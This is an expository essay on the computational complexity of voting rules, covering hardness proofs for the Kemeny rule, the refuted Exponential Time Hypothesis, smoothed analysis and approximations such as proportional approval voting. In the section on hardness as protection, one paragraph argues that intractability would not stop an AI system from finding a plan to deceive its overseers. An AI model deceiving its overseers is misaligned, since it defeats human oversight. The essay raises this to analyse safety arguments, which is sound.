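The construction that turned a graph into an election used two voters for each arrow, so the problem might have been hard only with many voters. In 2001 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proved that finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard with four voters, or any larger even number, but they did not settle the case of three. With two voters the problem is easy, because either voter's ballot is a best ranking.

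Hardness is more difficult to prove for odd numbers of voters because they can't tie on any pair of candidates. The graph then has an arrow between every two candidates, including arrows the reduction doesn't need. In 2019 Georg Bachmeier and colleagues proved hardness for seven voters. Peters's theorem of July 2026 settled the case of three after 25 years. It also covers every larger odd number, since adding two voters with opposite ballots doesn't change any margin. The Kemeny rule is therefore easy to compute for one or two voters and NP-hard for any fixed number of three or more.

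The reduction starts from MAX CUT. This problem asks whether we can divide the vertices of a graph into a left group and a right group so that at least k edges connect a left vertex to a right one. Peters represents each vertex by a block of six candidates, and the three voters rank them as follows:

| Voter | Ranking within a block |
|---|---|
| 1 | A E F B C D |
| 2 | B D F A C E |
| 3 | C D E A B F |

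Each of the 15 pairs has a majority of two to one. These majorities include three cycles that have no pair in common: D beats A, A beats B and B beats D; E beats B, B beats C and C beats E; and F beats C, C beats D and D beats F. Any ranking must overrule at least one majority in each cycle, so it overrules at least three. Only two of the 720 possible rankings overrule exactly three, namely ABCDEF and DAEBFC. Each block therefore represents a two-way choice, where ABCDEF puts the vertex on the left and DAEBFC puts it on the right.

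For each edge of the graph, Peters adds two more candidates, ℓ and r, and places them on the ballots so that ℓ's best position costs one unit less if at least one end of the edge is on the left, and r's best position costs one unit less if at least one end is on the right. An edge between the two groups therefore lowers the cost by two units, while an edge within a group lowers it by one. The total cost is then a known amount minus one unit for each edge between the groups, so a ranking with the lowest cost gives a division with the most such edges.

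A ranking could still reduce the disagreements involving edge candidates by breaking a switch. To prevent this, Peters replaces each of the six candidates in a block with M copies, where M = 1000(n + 1)⁴ and n is the number of vertices. Overruling a fourth majority in a switch now adds M² disagreements, while disagreements between an edge candidate and the copies come in units of only M. Disagreements among the edge candidates themselves add at most n⁴ in total, which is less than M.

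After some extra vertices are added to simplify the proof, the translation turns a graph with ten vertices into an election with about five trillion candidates. But the number of candidates grows roughly with the fifth power of the number of vertices, so the translation still takes polynomial time, which is fast enough to prove NP-hardness.

An AI model, OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, found the reduction. Peters had been asking models for a five-voter proof for some time, with little success. This time, Peters gave the model two earlier papers and warned it against an approach that looked like a dead end. After working on its own for about 6 hours and 45 minutes, it found a complicated five-voter reduction that used blocks of 26 candidates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 then tried the three-voter case and made little progress, but it left notes and scripts. Given these and the five-voter proof,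 GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found a three-voter reduction in roughly four hours.

Peters then spent many rounds simplifying the reduction with both models, and wrote the paper because current models "are really very bad at explaining their thinking to humans". Peters also worked with Claude models to write a version of the correctness proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

Peters notes that a small change to earlier proofs also shows hardness for three voters under the egalitarian Kemeny rule, which minimises the largest number of disagreements with any one voter, and the squared Kemeny rule, which minimises the sum of the squares of these numbers. Michael Lampis proved in 2022 that deciding the Kemeny winner is Θ₂ᵖ-complete with seven voters, and Peters thinks a similar proof will probably work for three.

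### Why some rules are easy

Plurality elects the candidate with the most first-place votes. Borda's rule gives a candidate one point on each ballot for every rival ranked lower. Copeland's rule gives a candidate one point for each rival it beats by a majority, and usually half a point for a tie. With 100 candidates, Copeland's rule needs 4,950 pairwise comparisons, while the Kemeny rule selects from about 10¹⁵⁸ possible rankings.

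| Rule | Who wins | Always elects a Condorcet winner | Finding the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Most first places | No | Polynomial time |
| Borda | Most points for rivals ranked lower | No | Polynomial time |
| Copeland | Most pairwise victories | Yes | Polynomial time |
| Kemeny | Top of the ranking with fewest disagreements | Yes | Θ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Dodgson | Fewest swaps needed | Yes | Θ₂ᵖ-complete |
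| Young | Fewest removals needed | Yes | Θ₂ᵖ-complete |

*Cycles and Intractability in a Large Class of Aggregation Rules* (Zwicker, 2018) shows that plurality, Borda and the Kemeny rule belong to one family. In this family, each ballot sorts the candidates into levels, and the rule picks the outcome that best fits the resulting margins. A plurality ballot has two levels, the voter's favourite and everyone else. Borda ballots are full rankings, but the outcome has two levels, the winner and everyone else. Zwicker proves that finding the outcome is in P if either the ballots or the outcome have only two levels, and NP-hard once both have three.

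The proof splits the margins into a Borda part and a cyclic part. Suppose three voters cast ABC and two cast BCA. Adding up each candidate's margins over its rivals and dividing by the number of candidates gives 2/3 for A, 4/3 for B and −2 for C. The differences between these scores are the Borda part, and the rest of each margin is the cyclic part.

| Pair | Margin | Borda part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
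| A over B | 1 | −2/3 | 5/3 |
| B over C | 5 | 10/3 | 5/3 |
| C over A | −1 | −8/3 | 5/3 |

The majorities here form no cycle, since A beats both rivals and B beats C. But the margins contain a cyclic component of strength 5/3 from A to B to C and back to A. If the outcome has only two levels, following this cycle leads down as often as up, so its effects cancel and only the Borda component matters. Borda's rule therefore elects B, even though A is the Condorcet winner.

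With three levels, the effects no longer cancel. Two steps of the cycle go down the ranking ABC and one goes up, so the cyclic part adds 5/3 to its score. For BAC, one step goes down and two go up, so the cyclic part subtracts 5/3. The Borda part alone gives BAC 20/3 and ABC 16/3. Adding the cyclic part gives ABC 7 and BAC 5, so the Kemeny rule chooses ABC.

A single cycle is easy to handle, but a large election can have many overlapping cycles, and a ranking that follows one may go against another. Zwicker shows that finding the best outcome can be as hard as a version of MAX CUT with three groups. The reduction replaces each edge between a and b with a cycle from a to x to b to y back to a, where x and y are new candidates. This cycle can add to the score only if a and b are on different levels, so the best outcome separates the ends of as many edges as possible.

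When the cyclic part is zero, the Kemeny and Borda rankings are the same and a program can find them quickly. The cyclic part is always zero when ballots have two levels, as in plurality or approval voting. An ordinary Kemeny ranking is also easy to compute whenever the majorities form no cycle, because the majority ranking then agrees with every pairwise majority. However, Zwicker proves that the three-level version can be NP-hard even when the majorities form no cycle, because of hidden cycles.

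The winner under Copeland's rule is easy to compute even when majority preferences form a cycle, so cycles alone don't make a rule hard. Copeland's rule uses the same majorities as the Kemeny rule, but it doesn't require breaking cycles by finding the ranking that disagrees least with the voters' preferences. In the three-voter cycle, every candidate gets one point, so they all tie.

Zwicker also calls majority cycles the engine behind Arrow's impossibility theorem. Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more candidates, no rule except a dictatorship can turn every profile into a ranking that respects unanimous preferences and orders each pair using only the voters' views of that pair. Majority voting on each pair meets both conditions, but its results sometimes form a cycle instead of a ranking. The Kemeny rule always produces a ranking, but its order of A and B can depend on where the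 voters place C. It considers the pairs together to find the best compromise, which also makes it hard to compute. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) cites several studies suggesting that majority cycles are rare in real elections.

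## What a worst-case hardness result shows

The Kemeny rule is NP-hard, but to conclude that no real system can apply it, one also has to assume that P ≠ NP, that running times grow fast enough to matter for inputs of realistic size, and that realistic inputs are among the hard ones. Nobody has proved the first assumption, and the other two fail in many cases.

### The status of P versus NP

As of early December 2026, nobody has published a proof that P = NP or that P ≠ NP. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, as Basu and Sabin report in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (2026). William Gasarch gives two reasons for this belief in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. The first is that many people have looked for fast programs for NP-complete problems and failed. The second, which Gasarch finds more convincing,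 is that a fast program for any one of these problems would lead to fast programs for every problem in NP. Gasarch doesn't regard either reason as a proof.

The hardness results covered so far depend on unproved assumptions to different degrees:

| Result | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|
| Solomonoff induction and AIXI are uncomputable | None |
| Planning with a hidden state and no time limit is undecidable | None |
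| Planning from compact descriptions takes exponential time | None |
| Planning a fixed number of steps with a hidden state takes more than polynomial time | P ≠ PSPACE, which is true if P ≠ NP |
| Finding Kemeny, Dodgson and Young winners takes more than polynomial time | P ≠ NP |
| Some decodable POMDPs take quasipolynomial time | The Exponential Time Hypothesis, now refuted |

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

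If P ≠ NP, NP-hard problems take more than polynomial time, but this assumption doesn't determine how much more. To get sharper lower bounds, researchers often started from a stronger assumption about 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a set of clauses with three conditions each. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, is that for some constant c > 0, every program for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables.

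In October 2026 AI models at Anthropic and OpenAI independently refuted the exponential time hypothesis. According to Anthropic's *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. OpenAI's algorithm takes about 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)) steps, according to Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually drops below cn for every constant c > 0. Both algorithms also count the satisfying assignments, and both companies supplied proofs in Lean. People soon found simpler arguments. John D. Cook's *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (2026) describes one by Shiva Kintali, and Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reports an 18-page proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass.

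The refutation removes the support for many conditional lower bounds, which are theorems of the form "if ETH is true, this problem takes at least this long". Under ETH, for example, the time needed to find k mutual friends among n people grows as n raised to a power proportional to k, so checking every group of k would be close to the best possible method. That theorem is still correct, but because ETH is false, it no longer gives any reason to believe the bound. The bound may still be true, as Fortnow notes.

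The quasipolynomial bound that Dobson and colleagues cite for decodable POMDPs is in the same position. A weaker hypothesis might restore part of a bound like this. Computational Complexity suggests assuming that, for some c between 0 and 1, no program solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps. Suppose a reduction turns formulas with n variables into planning problems of size N = 2^(√n). If solving the formulas needs 2^n steps, solving the planning problems needs N^(log₂ N). If the formulas need only 2^(n^0.9) steps, the planning problems still need N^((log₂ N)^0.8), which is more than any polynomial. But if c is 0.5, the bound shrinks to N steps, which doesn't rule out a polynomial-time algorithm.

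The new algorithm does not change NP-hardness or the best known running times for many NP-complete problems. Fortnow points out that it does not improve those times for the travelling salesman problem or the number-selection problem (Subset Sum), because translating these problems into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

The algorithm also has no practical use. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates from the parameters in OpenAI's paper that the version with the best bound is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, so no computer could store a formula long enough for the algorithm to do anything else. A method that Burkhard Monien and Ewald Speckenmeyer published in 1985 has a worse asymptotic running time, an exponential of about 1.618^n steps, but it is far faster on formulas of realistic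 size. With 100 variables it takes roughly 8 × 10²⁰ steps, while exhaustive search takes 1.3 × 10³⁰, over a billion times as many.

In the same month, an Anthropic model disproved another long-held assumption, that solving the 3SUM problem takes about n² steps. The problem is to find three numbers in a list of n numbers that add up to zero. The model found an algorithm that takes about n^1.9992 steps. For a list of a billion numbers, that saves less than 2% of the steps, even if each step takes no more work than before.

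### A lower bound for algebraic circuits

In November 2026, AI models also proved a major lower bound, VP ≠ VNP. Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs on the same day. Leslie Valiant had proposed VP ≠ VNP in the late 1970s as an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. It concerns circuits that can only add and multiply. The determinant of a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad − bc, and its permanent is ad + bc. For an n × n matrix, both are sums of products with one entry from each row and column, but the determinant gives half of the products a minus sign. Those signs allow much cancellation, and circuits of polynomial size can compute the determinant. The proofs show that no circuits of polynomial size can compute the permanent.

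The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives Anthropic's lower bound as exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)), where Ω hides a constant factor in the exponent. The best known circuits have size about 2ⁿ. If that constant were 1 and the logarithm natural, the lower bound would stay below n³ until n passed 500 billion. So a proof that a problem takes more than polynomial time can leave open whether the problem is hard at any size that matters.

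VP ≠ VNP is some evidence for P ≠ NP but doesn't imply it, since ordinary programs can do things that these circuits can't, such as inspecting the individual digits of a number. Aaronson lowered his estimate of the probability that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation of ETH, then raised it to 96% after the new proofs. A day later, he wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". Fortnow disagrees in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). He doesn't expect to live to see a proof by a person or a machine, because it would have to rule out every possible efficient program.

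Fortnow adds that if P = NP, the algorithm could still be too slow to use, and that if P ≠ NP, programs could still work well on the problems people care about. Basu and Sabin quote the cryptographer Nicky Mouha, who says that a proof of P = NP would make almost all cryptography breakable in theory, though not necessarily in practice. They also note that even if P ≠ NP, AI could find shortcuts for the specific problems that current encryption relies on.

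### Elections with few candidates or orderly preferences

A program can find a Kemeny ranking without checking every ranking. Let C(S) be the fewest disagreements possible when ranking only the candidates in a set S. Some candidate x must come last in S, so:

C(S) = min over x in S of [C(S without x) + the number of votes for x over y, summed over every other y in S]

The program computes C for all sets of one candidate, then all sets of two, and so on, storing each result. In the earlier three-voter cycle, the best ranking of A and B alone is AB, with one disagreement. Putting candidate C last adds two disagreements with voters who rank C above A and one with the voter who ranks C above B, which gives the total of 4 found before. This technique, dynamic programming, takes time roughly proportional to 2^m for m candidates, because there are 2^m sets.

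| Candidates | Possible rankings | Choices the program compares (m × 2^m) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 million | 10,240 |
| 20 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 21 million |
| 30 | 2.7 × 10³² | 32 billion |
| 60 | 8.3 × 10⁸¹ | 6.9 × 10¹⁹ |

This method easily handles an election with 20 candidates on a laptop, but one with 60 is infeasible. The number of voters hardly matters, since the program only has to count their pairwise preferences once. The new 3-SAT algorithm doesn't help either, because the obvious way to describe a ranking as a formula uses a variable for each pair of candidates, which is already 1,770 variables for 60 candidates.

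Parameterised complexity is the study of how running time depends on particular features of the input, such as the number of candidates, instead of on its total length. For example, the hardness of the Kemeny rule for three voters does not stop a three-person committee from using the rule to rank ten options, because the hard elections in Peters's proof have a vast number of candidates.

The voters' preferences can also make the problem easy. Preferences are single-peaked if the options lie on a line, like possible sizes of a budget, and each voter likes options less the further they are from that voter's favourite in either direction. With an odd number of voters, the median voter's favourite beats every other option in a pairwise majority vote. Against any larger budget, for example, it has the support of the median voter and everyone whose favourite is smaller, which is a majority. This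 makes it the Condorcet winner, which the Kemeny, Dodgson and Young rules all elect, so a program can find it by comparing options in pairs. Elkind and colleagues give a linear-time algorithm for checking whether a set of ballots is single-peaked.

This restriction becomes much weaker when the options differ in several respects. Under one definition that Elkind and colleagues study, every possible set of ballots over at most 4 options is single-peaked in two dimensions, and every set over at most 16 options is single-peaked in three. Assuming that opinions vary along three dimensions therefore rules out no set of ballots in an election with 16 options, and majority cycles remain possible.

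### Elections with random noise

Average-case analysis replaces the worst input with a random one. Xia and Zheng (2022), in *Beyond the Worst Case*, cite two proofs that Dodgson scores are usually easy to compute if every ballot is uniformly random. With 10,000 voters and 20 candidates, for example, a rival who beats candidate c typically does so by around 100 votes, so about 50 voters have to change sides. About 500 ballots place that rival directly above c, and a single swap on any of them changes that voter's side. Swaps against different rivals use different ballots, because only one candidate can be directly above c on any ballot. An algorithm can therefore compute the score by adding up the number of voters who have to change sides for each rival.

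Real ballots, however, are not uniformly random. Smoothed analysis, developed by Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng, is a compromise between worst-case and average-case analysis. It measures an algorithm's expected running time when an adversary chooses the input and random noise is then added. If that time is polynomial whatever the adversary chooses, the hard inputs must be rare and isolated. Smoothed analysis explains why the simplex method, a standard algorithm for optimisation problems, is fast in practice although it takes exponential time in the worst case.

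The Kemeny rule doesn't benefit in the same way. Xia and Zheng (2020) prove in *The Smoothed Complexity of Computing Kemeny and Slater Rankings* that, for a large class of noise models, a smoothed polynomial-time algorithm for finding the best ranking would imply RP = NP. Every NP problem would then have an efficient randomised algorithm, which most complexity theorists consider unlikely.

Their later paper shows that the effect of noise depends on the kind of noise and on the voting rule. In one model, each voter casts the ballot the adversary chose with some probability and a uniformly random ballot otherwise. If that probability is small but shrinks only polynomially as the number of candidates grows, Kemeny winners are hard to compute and Dodgson winners are easy. Suppose the adversary controls 1% of a million ballots. If all of these favour A over B, they contribute a margin of 10,000,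 while random variation in the margin among the other ballots is only about 1,000. The adversary's pattern of majorities can therefore survive the noise, which keeps the Kemeny problem hard. But with 20 candidates, nearly 50,000 of the random ballots rank a given rival directly above c, the candidate being scored, and the adversary can make only about 5,000 switches necessary. Adding up the required switches therefore still gives the Dodgson score.

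In another model, voters are sure about their top choices and rank the rest at random. Dodgson and Young winners remain hard to compute, under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. The adversary puts a hard election at the top of the ballots and adds dummy candidates below it. The noise only shuffles the dummies, which don't affect the Dodgson scores of the candidates at the top. This model seems closer to how people rank long lists, so noise alone is a weak reason to expect winners to be easy to compute.

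Agreement among voters is a better reason to expect that the Kemeny rule can be computed efficiently in practice. Xia and Zheng show that if the voters' underlying rankings are close to one another on average and the noise is limited, a dynamic programming algorithm for the rule runs in polynomial time with high probability. They also warn that under another published definition of smoothed polynomial time, checking all m! rankings of m alternatives counts as efficient.

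### Hardness as protection

Some researchers have hoped that intractability could protect elections from manipulation. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that, with three or more candidates, every non-trivial voting rule gives some voter a reason to misreport their preferences in some election. For example, a voter may rank a favourite's strongest rival last to hurt that rival's chances. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick suggested in 1989 that a rule could still resist manipulation if finding a successful false ballot took too long. In 1991 Bartholdi and James Orlin proved that finding one is NP-hard under the single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and passes those ballots to their next choices.

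NP-hardness is poor protection because it guarantees only that some elections are hard to manipulate, and the one a manipulator faces may be easy. In *The Geometry of Manipulation* (2012), Marcus Isaksson, Guy Kindler and Elchanan Mossel proved that some opportunities to manipulate can be found despite this hardness. If a rule treats all candidates alike and there are at least four of them, a random election with n voters and m candidates is open to manipulation with probability at least ε²/(10⁴n³m³⁰), where ε measures how far the rule is from a dictatorship. This bound shrinks only polynomially as n and m grow, but with 100 voters and five candidates it is below 10⁻³⁰, so the theorem alone doesn't show that manipulation is a practical danger.

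Experiments provide stronger evidence. In *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting* (2010), Toby Walsh tested random and real-world elections. In almost every one, a program could quickly find a successful manipulation by a single voter or prove that none existed. Elkind and colleagues add that many of the hardness results for manipulation no longer hold when preferences have a structure such as single-peakedness, so the same structure that makes it easier to find the right winner can also make the election easier to manipulate.

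Arguments that AI systems will be safe because harmful planning is intractable have the same weakness. The PSPACE-hardness of planning does not stop a system from finding a plan to deceive its overseers, because the system doesn't need the best plan or a method that works in every environment. A designer who wanted to rely on hardness would have to show that nearly every harmful plan is hard to find in the situations the system will face. Cryptographers aim for this kind of hardness by generating keys at random from a family of problems they believe to be hard on average, but nobody chooses an AI system's environment in this way.

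### Whether hardness rules out human-like AI

Iris van Rooij, who with Kwisthout and Wareham had argued that approximation can't rescue Bayesian models of the mind, later applied complexity theory to AI. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues imagine an engineer who can use any learning method and draw as many examples as needed of situations and appropriate human behaviour. The engineer has to produce a program, within a given length limit, whose behaviour is appropriate noticeably more often than chance. They prove that no method can always do this in polynomial time unless randomised programs can solve every problem in NP efficiently. They conclude that AI systems built in the near future will be at best "decoys" of human cognition.

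The proof uses Shuichi Hirahara's theorem that, given examples labelled 0 or 1, it is hard to tell whether some short program predicts all the labels correctly or no short program does much better than guessing. One could tell which is the case by running the engineer's method on the examples and testing the resulting program on new ones. The labels would be predictable exactly when that program did clearly better than chance.

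Michael Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the examples. Hirahara's theorem concerns sources of data that encode hard problems, and van Rooij and colleagues don't show that human behaviour is such a source. Guerzhoy argues that a repaired proof would have to define "human-like" precisely and account for each learning system's inductive biases, which make some patterns easier for it to learn than others.

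This objection doesn't affect the theorem, but it defeats the conclusion about AI. The reasoning behind that conclusion would also show that no program can learn to read handwritten digits, if any labelled data could count as "digits". Programs have read digits well for decades, because real digits are a small and regular part of what the theorem covers. Whether human behaviour is as easy to learn is an empirical question, and the models that refuted ETH are evidence that learning can produce advanced mathematical ability.

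A different argument accepts that AI can match people but predicts that it will gain little from being more intelligent. If a planner has ten options at each step and checks every sequence, it needs ten times the computation to look one step further ahead. Gwern Branwen's *Complexity no Bar to AI* (2014) replies to such arguments that complexity classes leave out constant factors, which can decide which of two systems is faster in practice. A system can also accept approximate answers, use randomness, avoid the hardest instances or acquire more hardware.

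Gwern also argues that a small advantage in ability can produce a large advantage in results. Suppose two players start with 50 coins each and bet one coin at a time until one has all 100. A player with a 51% chance of winning each bet wins all the coins about 88% of the time. Diminishing returns to computation might limit an AI system to a 1% edge on each decision, but that edge could still win most long contests against people, who face the same hard problems.

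## Whether approximate voting rules keep the properties of the exact ones

If an exact winner takes too long to compute, the natural response is to accept an approximation, which can be close to the ideal in score or share its properties. A value approximation is guaranteed to score close to the optimum on the ideal's objective, such as the number of disagreements that the Kemeny rule minimises. Property preservation means that an approximation keeps a stated property of the exact ideal, such as electing a Condorcet winner whenever one exists. Most approximation theorems concern the score, but people usually choose a voting rule for its properties. Voting is a good setting for comparing the two because the properties are exact axioms, which a rule either satisfies or violates.

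### Nearly optimal Kemeny rankings

Suppose 500,001 voters cast the ballot ABC and 500,000 cast BAC. A is the Condorcet winner, beating B by one vote. The Kemeny ranking is ABC, which has 500,000 disagreements with the voters. Swapping the top two candidates gives BAC, which has only 0.0002% more disagreements (500,001) but ranks the Condorcet winner second.

Even if it hardly matters whether A or B wins because they are practically tied, a small relative error can allow a much worse outcome when there are many candidates. Suppose 1,001 voters rank 403 candidates and all of them put Z last. 501 voters rank the other 402 candidates in one order, and 500 rank them in the reverse order. The best ranking is the one the 501 voters chose. It has 500 disagreements on each of the 80,601 pairs that don't include Z, or about 40.3 million in total. Moving Z from last place to first adds 1,001 disagreements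 for each of 402 rivals, or about 402,000, so the new ranking is within 1% of the optimum even though it puts every voter's last choice first.

Even a kind of dictatorship scores fairly well. Suppose a rule returns whichever voter's ballot has the fewest total disagreements with all the ballots. Two ballots can disagree on a pair of candidates only if at least one of them disagrees with the Kemeny ranking on that pair. The average ballot therefore has at most twice the minimum number of disagreements, and the returned ballot does at least as well as the average.

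A polynomial-time approximation scheme does much better. For every fixed ε > 0, it provides a polynomial-time algorithm whose result has a score at most (1 + ε) times the minimum. Claire Kenyon-Mathieu and Warren Schudy published a scheme for the Kemeny rule in 2007, which Peters cites among several approximation algorithms. The guarantee is very strong for an NP-hard problem, but it covers only the score. With ε = 0.01, it allows the ranking that puts Z first. A smaller ε would exclude that ranking, but excluding BAC in the first example would require an ε below 1/500,000. In general, ε would have to keep shrinking as elections grow, and the running time is polynomial only if ε stays fixed.

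A simple repair moves any Condorcet winner to the top of an approximate ranking. The procedure swaps two neighbouring candidates whenever a majority prefers the lower one, and stops when no such pair remains. Every swap reduces the number of disagreements, so the result still meets the original score guarantee. The procedure never swaps the same pair twice, because swapping back would increase the disagreements, so 403 candidates need at most 81,003 swaps. At the end, a Condorcet winner must be in first place, since otherwise a majority would prefer it to the candidate directly above it. Any ranking that no swap of neighbours improves therefore elects the Condorcet winner, even if it isn't the best ranking overall.

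### Dodgson approximations as new rules

Any algorithm that approximates Dodgson scores can also be used to choose a winner, by picking the candidate with the lowest approximate score. *Socially Desirable Approximations for Dodgson's Voting Rule* (Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues, 2014) argues that such an algorithm is "a voting rule in its own right" and should be judged by its properties as well as its accuracy. The paper says an approximation has ratio ρ if each candidate's approximate score is at least the true Dodgson score and at most ρ times that score.

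One polynomial-time algorithm has a ratio of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(m − 1) for m candidates, which is about 5.2 for 100 candidates. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can have a ratio that grows more slowly than log m. The algorithm is far less accurate than the Kemeny scheme, but it always elects a Condorcet winner if there is one. A Condorcet winner needs no swaps, so its true score is 0, and its approximate score is also 0 for any finite ratio. Every other candidate has a score of at least 1.

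The number of disagreements under the Kemeny rule is rarely zero, because every pair of candidates on which voters disagree adds to it. Peters's version of the score counts only the margins of overruled majorities. It has the same best ranking, but it changes what an approximation ratio means. In the election with 403 candidates, the minimum would become zero, so any finite ratio would exclude the ranking with Z at the top. Caragiannis and colleagues also warn that adding a constant to a score leaves the exact rule unchanged but makes approximating it a different problem.

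Approximations can even have desirable properties that Dodgson's rule lacks, such as monotonicity, which means that a winner still wins after some voters move it up their ballots. To see how Dodgson's rule can fail this, suppose that Y is winning, and a voter who ranked X first, Y second and Z third moves Y above X. If Y already beat X, this doesn't help Y. But Z is now directly below X and can pass it with one swap instead of two, so Z may overtake Y.

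Caragiannis and colleagues remove this defect by enlarging the set of winners. If a candidate wins an election under Dodgson's rule, their rule also makes it a winner in every election that differs only in some voters ranking it higher. This rule is monotonic and has a ratio of 2. The ratio is this low because moving Y up saves Z at most one swap on any ballot, and only on ballots where Z still needs at least one.

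No monotonic rule can have an approximation ratio below 2, even with unlimited computation. The proof uses an election with 18 voters and five candidates, where three candidates need four swaps each and the other two need at least 13. Whichever of the three wins, moving it up one place on two ballots leaves it still needing four swaps but reduces the number a rival needs to two. A monotonic rule must keep the same winner, which now needs twice as many swaps as the rival.

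| Required property | Lowest possible ratio | Ratio achieved in polynomial time |
|---|---|---|
| Always electing a Condorcet winner | 1 | order of log m |
| Monotonicity | 2 | order of log m |
| Homogeneity: copying every ballot equally often changes nothing | order of m log m | order of m log m |
| Smith consistency: the winner comes from the smallest group whose members all beat everyone outside it | order of n × m | order of n × m, a trivial guarantee |

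Here n is the number of voters. A rule that Nicolaus Tideman proposed as a simplification of Dodgson's achieves the ratio for homogeneity and is also monotonic. The last row shows that designers can't always add a property while staying close to the original score. Caragiannis and colleagues also prove that the ratio must grow at least in proportion to n for any rule that is independent of clones, which roughly means that adding near-copies of a candidate doesn't affect the result.

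Closeness to Dodgson's score may not be more important than these properties. *Dodgson's Rule Approximations and Absurdity* (2010) concludes that two relaxed versions of the rule are better for social choice than the original. One of them is the polynomial-time variant that treats voters as divisible.

A rule can also preserve a property without approximating the exact rule's score. Caragiannis, Covey and colleagues proved in *On the approximability of Dodgson and Young elections* (2009) that Young's score is NP-hard to approximate by any factor. But a fast rule can still elect a Condorcet winner whenever one exists, as Young's rule does, by comparing every pair of candidates and using Borda's rule if no candidate beats all the others.

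### Proportional approval voting and its guarantee

Committee elections show most clearly how accuracy and fairness can come apart. Each voter approves any number of candidates, and the rule elects a committee of k members. Proportional approval voting (PAV), which the Danish mathematician Thorvald Thiele proposed in 1895, gives a committee the score

Σ over all voters of (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/j)

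where j is the number of committee members that the voter approves. PAV elects the committee with the highest score. Because each additional member is worth less to the same voter, it is often better to represent someone new. For example, suppose that 60 voters approve candidates 1, 2 and 3, while 30 others approve candidates 4 and 5, and the committee has three seats. Giving all three seats to the larger group scores 60 × 11/6 = 110. Giving it two seats and the smaller group one scores 60 × 3/2 + 30 = 120, which is the maximum, so the seats match the sizes of the groups.

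*Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2014) turned this idea of proportionality into axioms. With n voters and k seats, a group of n/k voters is large enough to deserve one seat. A committee provides justified representation (JR) if, in every group of at least n/k voters who all approve the same candidate, at least one voter approves a committee member. Extended justified representation (EJR) covers larger groups: if at least ℓ × n/k voters all approve the same ℓ candidates, at least one of those voters must approve at least ℓ committee members. PAV always satisfies EJR, but finding its winning committee is NP-hard.

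Thiele also suggested a fast greedy version, which adds one member at a time and always chooses the candidate who raises the score most. It is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score. It doesn't even satisfy JR, as Aziz and colleagues show with an election that has 1,199 voters, 11 candidates and ten seats:

| Seat | Candidate | Increase in score from each |
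|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 and 4 | 162 |
| 3 | 7 | 147 |
| 4 to 10 | 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10 | 120.5 |
| None | 11 | 120 |

Candidate 11 has 120 supporters, who approve nobody else. This is just above n/k = 119.9, so JR entitles them to a seat, but candidate 11 misses it by half a point. Candidate 7 has a seat, although all 147 of its supporters also approve candidate 8, 9 or 10. Once those three have seats, removing candidate 7 would lower the score by only 73.5, but the greedy method never removes a candidate it has chosen. Replacing candidate 7 with candidate 11 would raise the score from 1,314.5 to 1,361, which is the maximum. The greedy committee has 96.6% of the maximum score and still violates JR. According to Aziz and colleagues, Luis Sánchez-Fernández and colleagues proved that the greedy method satisfies JR for committees of up to five members but not for larger ones.

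A reverse greedy method starts with all the candidates and repeatedly removes the one whose removal lowers the score least. It would find the best committee in this example, where it has to remove only one candidate. But Papasotiropoulos (2026), in *Reverse Sequential Proportional Approval Voting Rule*, proves that the score of the committee it chooses can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the optimum. For every ℓ, there is also an election in which a group of voters that deserves ℓ committee members gets none. The method satisfies EJR if it removes at most two candidates, but it can fail whenever it removes more. It may drop a candidate because others seem to represent the same voters, and later drop those others too.

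LiquidFeedback, an online platform for group decisions, uses the reverse greedy method to order participants' proposals. An early justification for this choice included the claim that the method has a stronger proportionality guarantee than it does. Haris Aziz showed that the claim was false, and a correction followed.

### Local search keeps the guarantee

Some researchers had conjectured that finding a committee that satisfies EJR is NP-hard. In 2018, Aziz, Elkind and colleagues refuted this in *On the Complexity of Extended and Proportional Justified Representation* with a simple local search. It starts with any committee and keeps swapping a member for a non-member as long as some swap would raise the PAV score by at least n/k².

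The argument for JR shows where n/k² comes from. Suppose a committee leaves out a group of at least n/k voters who all approve some candidate c.

1. Adding c would raise the score by at least n/k, since everyone in the group would go from approving no members to approving one.
2. Now consider removing each committee member in turn. A voter who approves j members loses 1/j in each of j cases, for a total of 1. Voters in the group lose nothing, so the k losses add up to at most n − n/k.
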